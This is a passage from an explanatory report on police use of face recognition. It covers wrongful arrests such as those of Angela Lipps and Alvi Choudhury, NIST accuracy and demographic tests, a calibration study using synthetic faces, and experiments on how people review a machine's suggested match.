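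Lipps is suing the city and the detective, alleging that she and the woman in the videos differed in build, facial features and tattoos. Her lawsuit also claims that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and had no unexplained money, and that he did not disclose that the search had used the fake card (Carmenaty, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest tied to facial recognition*). West Fargo police told MPR News they had not had enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

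According to the dates in her lawsuit, Lipps spent 163 days in custody, a little over five months, from her arrest by marshals on 14 July 2025 until she left jail on 24 December. Some news reports say five months and others say six. She spent the first 108 days in Tennessee. According to the lawsuit, authorities there were resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, while FindLaw attributes the delay to her contesting extradition. Fargo's police had sought the warrant that led to her arrest, but on either account they were not responsible for every day of the delay.

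The 55 days in North Dakota are harder to excuse. According to a police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026), prosecutors learned on 30 October that Lipps was in the county jail, but police said they did not find out until 5 December. A detective first interviewed her on 19 December. Her lawyer had bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and prosecutors dismissed the charges within five days of the interview.

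Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. In March 2026 Zibolski acknowledged errors and said he had only just learned about the fake card. He temporarily barred his officers from using other police departments' face recognition. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Her lawyer says police have never formally cleared her (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

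Zibolski also defended the arrest by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had found probable cause. That defence is weak if, as Lipps alleges, the detective had not told them which photograph the software had searched.

### Alvi Choudhury, England

The British case, which became public in 2026, ended more quickly. Thames Valley Police were looking for a burglar in Milton Keynes. A face recognition search of the Police National Database, using a still from a security camera, returned Alvi Choudhury, who lived more than 100 miles away in Southampton. Hampshire Police arrested him at Thames Valley's request, according to his solicitor, Gould, in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*.

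Choudhury had no convictions. His photograph, taken more than four years before the burglary, was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Gould believes that the officers who reviewed the match saw two Asian men and overlooked the clear differences between them. This is an inference by a lawyer who is pursuing a claim against both forces.

Officers held Choudhury for almost ten hours. When the officers assigned to interview him saw him, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the still. Someone without technical knowledge could have made a similar check before the arrest by comparing the still with a recent photograph of him.

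### The other known cases

In April 2026 the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler listed 14 American cases, including those of Williams, Dillon and Lipps. Jalil Richardson's arrest, reported in June, brings the total to 15. The table shows the other 12, including Richardson's.

| Person | Police who made or sought the arrest | Date of arrest | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | Ten days in jail; police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
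| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | Held for three days; his arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland police departments | June 2021 | Six months in jail; lived in Oklahoma |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | Became public in January 2025 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 | An officer confirmed the match by eye |
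| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | November 2022 | Arrested in Georgia; had never been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 | Eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | September 2023 | A truck driver who later sued |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | Became public in January 2026 |
| Trevis Williams | New York City | April 2025 | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
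| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 | Became public in February 2026 |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville | March 2026 | Nearly three months in jail; at work 400 miles away during the crime |

The true number is higher, because the list omits cases such as Alain Vizcay Osorio's. Kentucky prosecutors dropped a cheque fraud charge against him after he showed that he was not at the bank, according to ID Tech. A federal judge recently allowed his suit against a Kentucky detective to proceed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records the case of another man, Jason Vernau. Its summary of a Washington Post investigation also includes Francisco Arteaga, whom New Jersey authorities allegedly detained for four years after a misidentification in 2019.

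Lipps's lawyer said he believed hers was the longest AI-related wrongful detention in American history, according to Biometric Update. Even without counting Arteaga's case, Kimberlee Williams was probably in jail more than a week longer than Lipps, from 23 June until mid-December 2021.

The number of wrongful arrests beginning with a face recognition search that the ACLU knew of rose from at least seven in 2024 to 15 in June 2026. Some of these arrests take years to become public, so the rise does not show that they are becoming more common. Williams's arrest in 2021, for example, took almost five years to become public.

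Nearly all of the people arrested in the first seven cases were Black. Yu and Wessler report that most of the people on their longer list are also Black, though it now includes several white people. These cases can't be used to measure how the software's error rate differs between groups, because there are too few of them and which ones become known depends too much on who finds a lawyer.

### How the uncertainty disappeared

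Like Dillon's "93% match", the similarity score in Richardson's case reached investigators as a percentage. According to the ACLU complaint, Jacksonville sheriff's staff described the result as an "85% match". Their only further step was to show the victim a line-up. A percentage is especially misleading because it looks like a probability and has no other obvious meaning.

Leaving out the score can be just as harmful if a weak match is then presented to detectives as a strong one. In 2015 the same sheriff's office used FACES to search for a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. The software gave Willie Lynch a low score, but an analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal history and said he was the likely culprit. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives admitted that they had never seen the other candidates. Lynch maintained that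 the match was false, but his case does not establish that the software was wrong.

Police were told less about how Kimberlee Williams had been identified, and how uncertain the identification was, as her name passed from one department to another. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was already a suspect in the first county, according to Yu and Wessler, whose organisation represents her. One search by an unknown person had led three police departments to investigate her, and two of them may not have known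 there had been a search.

A line-up can then seem to confirm the search result. In a fair line-up of six, an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than anyone else, so his chance is at most one in six. Police usually choose the other five, called *fillers*, because they resemble the suspect. A suspect found by a face search will probably look more like the culprit than the fillers do, even if he is innocent. By the ACLU's count, witnesses picked the wrong person from such a line-up in more than half of the 15 cases.

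The error can also go uncorrected when police hold no line-up. In the cases of Parks, Sawyer, Kimberlee Williams and Lipps, an officer compared the pictures and thought they showed the same person. The officer's comparison relies largely on the same resemblance that the software found, whereas an alibi, a bank record or a fingerprint from the scene is independent of it.

Finally, information was lost when police applied for a warrant. Dillon and Lipps both allege that a detective withheld facts that would have made a judge doubt the match. Yu and Wessler say that Maryland police did not tell the court they had relied on face recognition at all, which would have kept the judge from asking how good the probe image was.

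### Errors that never come to light

These cases don't show how often a face search leads to a wrongful arrest. Calculating that rate would require a count of all the arrests that followed a search and a reliable way to find out which were wrong, and nobody has either for the United States. Florida's FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida. Dividing Florida's few known cases by that number would give a tiny but meaningless error rate, because many searches lead to no arrest and an unknown number of wrongful arrests never become public.

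Between 2020 and 2024, Miami police ran 2,500 face recognition searches, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database. Police or prosecutors told fewer than 7% of the defendants that they had used face recognition. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can still argue that police arrested the wrong person, but has no reason to ask for the image police searched with or the list of candidates the system returned.

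The known cases also over-represent people with good alibis. Kimberlee Williams, Reid, Dillon, Lipps and Richardson all lived hundreds of miles from the crime or in another state, and several could prove where they had been. If the software wrongly matched someone to a crime in his own neighbourhood and he had been at home alone that evening, he would find it much harder to prove the match wrong, and a jury might convict him.

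## Tests of how accurate and well calibrated the algorithms are

A laboratory that already knows who is in each photograph can count an algorithm's mistakes, whereas nobody can count the wrongful arrests that stay hidden. NIST has tested face recognition this way for years. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the companies never see.

### Good photographs and poor ones

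In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition to governments, announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported more than 40% fewer errors in searches of visa and border photographs than in 2025. The announcement includes no error rates, and a 40% reduction could be from 10% to 6% or from 0.10% to 0.06%.

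*FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page from another vendor, Neurotechnology, repeats error rates that NIST published in March 2023. The table shows the lowest rate any algorithm achieved on each test. The middle column uses a threshold at which 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery returned a false match. The gallery held 1.6 million images unless noted otherwise.

| Photographs searched | Missed the right person, with threshold | Did not rank the right person first, no threshold |
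|---|---|---|
| Mugshots, gallery of 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Mugshots | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Webcam pictures | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Border pictures taken ten or more years apart | 1.23% | 0.45% |
| Immigration kiosk pictures | 4.77% | 3.87% |
| Profile views | 5.89% | 5.17% |

These results are very good for mugshots. If comparisons are independent, wrongly returning someone in 0.3% of searches of 12 million images means a false match rate of about one in four billion per comparison. The earlier example of a search of a million faces assumed a rate of one in a million, which is far too pessimistic for the best software and a good photograph.

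The kiosk pictures are closer to what a shop's camera records. The camera sits above a touchscreen, so most people are looking down, and it sometimes cuts off part of a tall person's face. Even the best algorithms made nearly 50 times as many errors on these pictures as on mugshots.

Neurotechnology's algorithm ranked the right person first in 95% of the kiosk searches, but it missed the right person in 24% when the threshold was applied. So in at least 19% of searches, the right person ranked first but scored below the threshold. NIST (2019) described the same problem in at least 5% of images, where the scores of true and false matches were too similar to tell apart and a human had to decide.

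Algorithms have improved since then. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), one of the NIST researchers who run these tests, says that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the gallery contains a photograph of the person that isn't too old, and the probe is unmanipulated and has only limited quality problems. Grother still lists exceptions, including twins and partly covered faces. A detective can judge the quality of a picture but usually doesn't know whether the culprit is in the gallery.

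Grother also tested this on himself by adding his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people. Algorithms ranked him first, with a high score, even from a picture in which his head was turned by 90 degrees, though they failed on a few other pictures. A test of one man's face can't give an error rate, but it shows that the best software can now identify someone from a poor photograph.

Poor pictures can also cause false matches. In one of Grother's examples, an image of only 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a picture of somebody else. False matches became more common as the head turned away from the camera. The probe image in Robert Dillon's case had low resolution and showed a turned face, so its poor quality may partly explain his "93% match".

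Old gallery photographs cause misses, especially if the person was young when photographed. In a gallery of 1.6 million, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose gallery photographs were taken ten years before the search, when they were in their early teens.

Recognition from video has improved most. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) compared the best miss rates in 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The rates fell from 26% to 1% in a public space, from 35% to 5% on a concourse, and from 62% to 20% on television footage of celebrities, whose heads were often turned. But the galleries in these tests held between 480 and 48,000 people, far fewer than a national police database. In a separate test with cooperative subjects and long lenses, recognition was possible at 300 metres but much less accurate at 650 metres and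 beyond.

### Differences between groups of people

These averages combine groups for which the same software has very different error rates. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with a gallery of about 350,000 adults, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. The groups were men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. The probes were good-quality, visa-style photographs.

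When the person searched for was not in the gallery, one algorithm wrongly returned a match about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate of these errors was more than three times that of Eastern European women. A police force can therefore avoid much of this disparity by choosing a different algorithm.

The 200-fold difference partly reflects who was in the gallery. It held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and most false matches are between people in the same group. Dividing by 3.4 still leaves a difference of about 60-fold per comparison.

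The same document gives an invented example of how such differences grow in a search. Suppose a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and false matches occur only between people of the same sex. The false match rate is one in 100,000 for women and one in ten million for men. A search for a woman outside the gallery then produces 0.2 false matches on average, 25 times the 0.008 for a man, although women are a fifth of the gallery.

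Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real police work. NIST accepts that it lacks pictures with every kind of defect, but replies that false matches differ between groups even with good photographs. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an algorithm can give pairs of strangers from one group higher scores than pairs from another, possibly because it was trained on too few faces from that group. A poor picture may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm. Photography more clearly affects misses. For example, a camera that underexposes dark skin will produce more of them.

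NIST advises operators to set the match threshold based on the group with the most false positives. This reduces false positives for that group but causes more missed matches for everyone. It has no effect on police searches that don't use a threshold.

Some developers adjust each score according to the other scores in the gallery, which can keep the false positive rate more even. The same two photographs may then get different scores in different galleries. A detective who is told "93%" would need to know both the algorithm and the gallery to interpret it.

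### One calibration for everyone

NIST measures how often scores pass a threshold. A laboratory that reports likelihood ratios also has the problem that the same score can be stronger evidence for one group than for another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 0.8 occurs in one in ten pairs of pictures of the same person. Among pairs of pictures of different people, it occurs once in 10,000 overall, but once in 5,000 in one group and once in 25,000 in another. A laboratory that calibrates on pooled data from all groups reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for this score. The correct ratio is 500 for the first group and 2,500 for the second. If the prior odds are 1 to 100, the reported ratio implies a 91% probability that the pictures show the same person, while the correct probabilities are 83% for the first group and 96% for the second.

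Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, measured this effect in November 2026. Hardly any large sets of real surveillance pictures show known people from each group, so Geradts used image generators to create 4,991 people across 18 ancestry groups, two genders and five age bands. A vision-language model, software that interprets both images and text, checked that each passport photograph matched its description, and Geradts removed people who looked too much like someone else in the set.

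Another program placed each person in 13 everyday scenes, such as a street or a shop. Geradts degraded these pictures to resemble CCTV stills in which the face was about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and simulated video from six types of camera. Eight face recognisers then compared the resulting 689,484 pairs of pictures. Seven were open-source, and the other, System C, is a commercial product used in forensic work. Every different-person pair showed two people of the same ancestry and gender, who are harder to tell apart than people paired at random.

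For each recogniser, Geradts fitted one calibration line for everyone and another for each ancestry group, and tested them on people whose data had not been used in the fitting. The difference between the likelihood ratios from the shared line and from a group's own line shows how far off the shared line is for that group.

Groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On CCTV stills and video, the recognisers falsely matched strangers from the South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean groups two to three times as often as average, and hardly ever falsely matched Europeans. Relative to the average group, the shared line made likelihood ratios about 2 times too high for Indonesian faces and about 2.6 times too low for Northern European faces. The difference between these extremes was more than fivefold when averaged over seven recognisers, and about sevenfold for System C on CCTV stills.

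The newest recogniser had the best Cllr, the usual measure of how good likelihood ratios are, on CCTV stills and undegraded scenes, but it had the largest gap between groups on video. Adding image quality to the calibration greatly improved another recogniser's Cllr on video, from 0.44 to 0.26, but left the group gap unchanged. Better software or an allowance for blur therefore doesn't necessarily close the gap between groups.

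### Why the overall score hides the error

System C had an apparently good overall Cllr of 0.127 on CCTV stills, but its Cllr for individual groups ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. A laboratory that publishes only the overall figure hides this difference.

Cllr changes little when strong evidence is given a likelihood ratio that is wrong by a factor of two. For a same-person pair, a ratio of 1,000 gets a penalty of 0.0014 bits and a ratio of 500 gets 0.0029, although the lower ratio would halve the posterior odds in a trial.

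Geradts rejects the obvious remedy, calibrating each group separately, for two serious reasons. The laboratory would have to know and verify the suspect's group, and a court would have to accept ethnicity as part of the calculation. Geradts also points out that separate calibration did not improve the overall Cllr, but this argument is weaker because the same study shows that the overall Cllr can fail to reveal this kind of error.

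### Checks on real faces

The image generator could have caused some of these differences. If it makes people from one group look too similar, any recogniser will confuse them more often. This did happen to some extent, as Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates but only 26% of the Northern European ones.

Geradts therefore repeated the test with a second image generator and with two collections of real faces, BFW and RFW, mainly celebrity pictures from the web. BFW has 800 people, and Geradts drew 4,000 people from RFW. The table, calculated from the results, shows how many times more the shared line overstated the evidence for the worst-affected group than for the group at the other extreme.

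| Test pictures | Difference between extreme groups, range over recognisers |
|---|---|
| 1,008 synthetic descriptions, first generator | 5.0 to 8.7 times |
| The same descriptions, second generator | 2.3 to 3.0 times |
| Real faces, BFW | 5.9 to 14.8 times |
| Real faces, RFW | 1.6 to 2.3 times |

In both collections of real faces, the shared line overstated the evidence for Indian faces and understated it for white ones. This is good evidence that the generator did not create the bias. For East Asian faces, the line overstated the evidence on BFW but slightly understated it on RFW.

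The size of the effect is much less certain. It was less than half as large with the second generator, and small on RFW, where the pictures were good enough to keep same-person and different-person scores far apart in every group. A court therefore shouldn't apply "fivefold" as a correction in a particular case. Geradts also did not run System C on BFW or RFW, so the evidence for a gap in the commercial product's likelihood ratios comes only from synthetic faces. On a third set of real photographs, which had no names attached, System C's false match rate was nearly nine times as high for Indian faces as for white ones.

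### Look-alikes

A system that is well calibrated on average can still give a high likelihood ratio to two different people who look alike. Geradts tested this with pairs of synthetic look-alikes. Between 74% and 84% of the pairs received a ratio above 1, which wrongly supports the conclusion that they are the same person, and 7–9% received a ratio above 100.

If a system is perfectly calibrated, at most 1% of the different-person pairs in its reference population can receive a likelihood ratio above 100. More than 1% of the look-alike pairs did because Geradts had selected them for their resemblance, which is also how a database search selects candidates.

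Identical twins are an extreme case. They make up about 0.7% of Americans, according to Grother. Grother thinks human examiners may still be better than algorithms at telling twins and siblings apart if the pictures are good.

### What score normalisation repaired

Geradts also tried to reduce the group differences without using ethnic labels. This was the adjustment mentioned earlier, which lowers a probe's scores if it resembles many of 600 unrelated faces, known as a *cohort*:

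$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score against the suspect}-m}{s}$$

The normalised score is (score − m)/s, where m is the average of the probe's scores against the cohort and s is their standard deviation. One version calculates m and s from only the 100 highest of these scores. Suppose two probes each score 0.60 against their suspects, and s is 0.05 for both. The first resembles many people in the cohort, so its m is 0.45 and its normalised score is 3. The second has an m of 0.35, so its normalised score is 5.

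On synthetic video, the version using the 100 highest scores reduced the difference in likelihood ratios between the extreme groups from 5.6-fold to 2.3-fold and cut misses from 53% to 30%. On CCTV stills, the difference between the extreme groups fell less, from 4.9-fold to 3.6-fold. The difference between women and men did not shrink on the synthetic faces, and it grew slightly on BFW.

The same version, which bases normalisation on the 100 highest scores, failed a more important test. Geradts applied a calibration line trained on synthetic CCTV stills to SCface, a collection of real surveillance-camera photographs of 130 people. With this version, 4–7% of different-person pairs received a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly supports the claim that both pictures show the same person. The figure was 0.5% when normalisation used the whole cohort. A laboratory that chose its method by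 looking only at group differences would therefore have produced misleading evidence against innocent people more often.

The whole-cohort version had a Cllr of 0.020 on SCface, almost as low as the 0.018 for a line trained on SCface itself. This suggests that a laboratory could calibrate with synthetic faces if it lacks real ones. But Geradts chose this combination after comparing several, so it needs testing on other surveillance pictures. SCface is also too small to show whether normalisation makes likelihood ratios equally reliable for different groups, and its mostly Croatian subjects are too similar in ancestry.

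### When two programs disagree

Programs that analyze mixed DNA samples have a similar problem, because each calculates a likelihood ratio from its own statistical model. In the Hillary murder prosecution in New York, two of these programs led to different conclusions about the same sample.

Two programs can disagree about a sample even if both are well calibrated. Similarly, two weather forecasters can disagree about tomorrow because they use different measurements, even if it rains on 70% of the days when each gives a 70% chance. Calibration describes how a program performs over many statements, so it doesn't settle which program is right about the one sample in a court case. If two validated programs disagree about whether that sample includes the defendant, the jury should at least be told. A laboratory that runs only one program would never discover the disagreement.

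### What laboratory tests leave out

Tests can also exclude the hardest pictures without anyone noticing. With its default settings, System C found no face in 22% of Geradts's images, mostly small faces from CCTV and video. After Geradts lowered the minimum distance between the eyes, that share fell to 3.3%. A test run with the default settings would have shown better accuracy because the software had skipped a fifth of the pictures. Declining to search a tiny face is sensible, but anyone publishing an error rate should also report how often it happened.

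Geradts simulated the blur and compression of surveillance cameras, but images in real cases can have other problems. A detective may crop a still or photograph a screen before anyone runs a search, as an officer apparently did in Dillon's case. Synthetic people also don't age or change expression as real people do, so the same-person comparisons were probably too easy.

The software a police force uses may be older than the versions in the latest tests. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, but two from 2014 failed to match them. A force that cites a vendor's current ranking needs to check which version it runs. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) addressed part of this problem for British police by testing a specific version of the Idemia algorithm in an operational setting.

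The main limitation of most of these tests is that they stop before a person looks at the candidate list. Grother treats the algorithm and the human reviewer as one system, whose false positive rate depends on both. Suppose police run 1,000 searches without a threshold, and in half of them the culprit is not in the gallery. The software will return 500 lists containing only innocent people. If reviewers wrongly pick someone from one in ten of those lists, police get 50 wrong names. An algorithm that reduces misses from 5% to 0.1% would put the right person on about 25 more of the other 500 lists. It would not by itself prevent any of the 50 errors, and it might cause more if it also finds more convincing look-alikes.

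## Experiments on people who check a machine's suggestion

When police search without a threshold for someone who isn't in the gallery, only the reviewer can stop the search from producing a wrong name. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by giving them candidate lists or pairs of pictures for which the researchers knew the correct answers. In several experiments they varied only the order of the candidates, the scores or the machine's stated answer, and measured how much people's judgements changed.

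### Fingerprint examiners who thought it was casework

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions*, tested 23 working fingerprint examiners who logged in to their usual remote system and believed they were doing ordinary casework. (AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system.) This makes the study unusually realistic, because people often behave differently when they know they are being tested.

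Each examiner received 160 traces of medium or low quality. Half came with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20, and the examiner had to reach a conclusion on every candidate. That made 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The researchers put the true match into 1,832 of the lists, either first, near the top, near the bottom or last. They showed different examiners the same trace with its match in different positions, to separate the effect of position from the difficulty of the trace.

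The examiners failed to identify the true match in 27.4% of the lists that contained it. The rate was 26% when the match was first in the list, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% when it was last. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Dror and Wertheim nevertheless conclude that the ranking influenced the examiners, based mainly on how long they spent on each print. Examiners looked longest at the true match when it was first, and they missed it more often when they looked only briefly, especially if it was lower in the list. But an examiner who wrongly dismisses a print stops looking at it, so a short comparison may be a result of the miss rather than its cause. In a later experiment from the same project, with new prints, the match's position had no clear effect on misses or comparison times. A more complicated analysis of that experiment found some effects,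 but several were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The examiners also made 49 false identifications. In 37 of these, the examiner marked more than one print on the same list as a match, which can't be right and may have been a clicking error. With or without those cases, the false identifications were concentrated in the top two places on the list.

The ranking may have caused false identifications to concentrate at the top of the list, but the software also puts the most similar prints there, and similar prints are easier to confuse. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred when the true match was further down the same list. That doesn't settle the question, because a close lookalike can fool an examiner even when the true match comes later. Another of their experiments, in which they shuffled some of the lists, provides better evidence. False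 identifications were again concentrated at the top, but there were only 31 of them, and the analysis of position combined shuffled and unshuffled lists.

The gallery held the prints of only about 3,000 people, so the lists probably contained few close non-matches. The study therefore can't show how often the same examiners would have accepted a close non-match such as Brandon Mayfield's print, which came from a far larger gallery.

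### Passport staff and long candidate lists

Reviewers can do badly even when no ranking influences them. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of Australian Passport Office staff, who use face recognition to find people applying for a second passport under another name. Software from Cognitec, whose product also searches Britain's Police National Database, picked eight lookalikes for each applicant from over a million passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar lookalike with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They showed the faces in random order and gave staff 18 seconds per list.

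| Group | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 48 students and members of the public | 47.6% |
| 24 passport reviewers | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not here" every time would have scored 50%. The passport reviewers checked about 60 such lists a day in their normal work and did no better than the students. Years of service made no difference to accuracy.

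The specialists did better mainly because they picked fewer wrong people. On lists without the applicant, their error rate was about 25 percentage points lower than the other groups'. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "not here" about as often as everyone else. A police reviewer needs this ability to reject a lookalike, but seven specialists are too few to show how good specialists are in general. The study also doesn't show whether training made them better or whether people who were already good at the task became specialists.

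One of the researchers later wrote in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (Route Fifty, 2018) that the average person in this study chose the wrong face 40% of the time. The photographs were better than most stills from security cameras, but some of the pairs were taken nearly ten years apart. Police reviewers can also take longer than 18 seconds. The 40% figure therefore can't be applied directly to police work, but it suggests that the one-in-ten rate of wrong picks assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 searches is optimistic for an untrained reviewer.

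*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images From Large Galleries?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners picked the wrong person more often and found the right one less often. In Robert Williams's case, Michigan State Police had 243 candidates, and the examiner chose the ninth.

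A longer list gives a reviewer more chances to accept an innocent face. If the reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance of accepting at least one is about 10% for a list of 10, 39% for a list of 50 and 63% for a list of 100. The real increase is probably smaller, because faces further down the list usually look less like the probe.

Heyer and colleagues also found that faster judgements were more accurate, but in Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, brief comparisons were associated with more errors. People may decide quickly because the answer is obvious or because they aren't looking carefully, so telling reviewers to slow down would not necessarily make them more accurate.

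### How a label moves the threshold in a person's head

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied what happens when people see an answer before giving their own. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who made mistakes on two easy pairs of celebrity photographs. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the two were different people to "absolutely certain" that they were the same person.

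One group saw only pairs of faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, either "same person" or "different people". The researchers told some of these volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels were wrong half the time.

The researchers interpreted the results using *signal detection theory*, which treats a person much like face recognition software with a threshold. The viewer forms some impression of how similar two faces are and answers "same" if that impression is stronger than an internal threshold, called the *criterion*. A label could change the answers by making the viewer worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, or by moving the criterion.

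The theory measures these two effects separately. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people call "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that they call "same". Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. d′ measures how well the person can tell the two kinds of pair apart, with 0 meaning guessing. The criterion, c, measures how readily the person says "same", with a lower value meaning more readily.

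| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

In an earlier experiment, Fysh and Bindemann found that wrong labels made people less accurate, and suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Distraction would lower d′. If d′ fell to 1.0 and the criterion stayed at 0.16, for example, people would recognise fewer matching pairs (63%) and wrongly accept more non-matching ones (25%). Howard and colleagues instead found that people accepted more pairs of both kinds with the "same person" label than with the "different people" label, which is also the effect of lowering a threshold in software.

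The slightly lower d′ for the "same person" label could be due to chance, though the experiment can't rule out a small loss of discrimination. The clearest evidence against a large loss is that discrimination was almost identical in all three conditions when the researchers calculated it from the full seven-point ratings.

Moving the criterion can be reasonable. If a reliable system reports a match, the prior odds are higher, so a sensible person needs less resemblance to be convinced. But the labels in this experiment were no more accurate than chance, and nobody had told the volunteers how reliable the labels were.

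Even with a reliable system, a detective can make a mistake by treating the reviewer's agreement as independent confirmation. In this experiment, a "same" answer had a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (70% divided by 19%) when the reviewer saw no label, and about 2.9 when the reviewer had first seen the "same person" label. If a candidate had a 50% chance of being the right person beforehand, a "same" answer would raise that to 79% without the label and 74% with it. The label weakened the evidence somewhat, but the answer was weak evidence even without the label, because untrained people find such pairs difficult.

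The label had almost the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. Showing a reviewer any earlier answer, including a colleague's, can therefore cause this problem. In the Mayfield case, the verifier John Massey already knew that another examiner had declared a match.

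### People helped by an accurate system

Howard and colleagues used labels that were wrong half the time, but modern software is much more accurate. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with more realistic systems in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022). Adults recruited online in Britain first judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with a system's answer beside each pair. In most of the experiments, the system erred on the pairs that a real algorithm had scored closest to its threshold. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock repeated the test in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) with 160 Americans, who judged an easier set of 80 pairs, half of them with the system's help.

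| Experiment | People alone | People with system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, system gives answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| 2022, system also gives a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| 2022, accurate system, accuracy disclosed | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| 2022, accurate system, accuracy not disclosed | 74.3% | 81.2% | 92.9% |
| 2022, poor system, accuracy disclosed | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
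| 2022, poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 76.0% | 75.0% | 54.8% |
| 2022, system errs on pairs easy for people | 75.3% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| 2022, system errs on pairs hard for people | 76.5% | 83.1% | 90.5% |
| 2024 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

An accurate system always helped people, but on average they never did as well as the system alone. In the first experiment, the system made two errors in 84 pairs, and the average person using it made about 14. At least 12 of these must have come from overruling a correct answer, even though the researchers had told participants how accurate the system was.

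People also accepted some of the system's mistakes. In the experiment with easy errors, the system was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Accuracy on those pairs fell when people saw the system's wrong answer, although Carragher and Hancock had expected people to correct these obvious errors and so outperform the system.

The poor system did little harm, even when participants did not know how poor it was. They seem to have noticed its mistakes and relied on it less. Police reviewers would find it harder to notice such mistakes, because they usually don't learn which past candidates were right.

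Adding a similarity score made no clear difference to people's results, although a score near the threshold could in principle have warned them to look more carefully.

In the 2024 experiment, the 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the system typically gained 10 percentage points in accuracy from its help, compared with about 6 for the 30 who didn't. But the trusting group also accepted more of its errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, both groups judged about 78% correctly without seeing its answer. When the wrong answer appeared beside the faces, accuracy fell to 53% for people who trusted the system and 67% for those who didn't. This comparison rests on only two system errors per person, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

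Fifteen of the 160 people scored 100% with the system's help, which required correcting both of its errors and accepting all of its correct answers. People who did at least as well as the system tended to be good at matching faces already. Some of the perfect scores may have been luck, because each person judged only 40 pairs with help.

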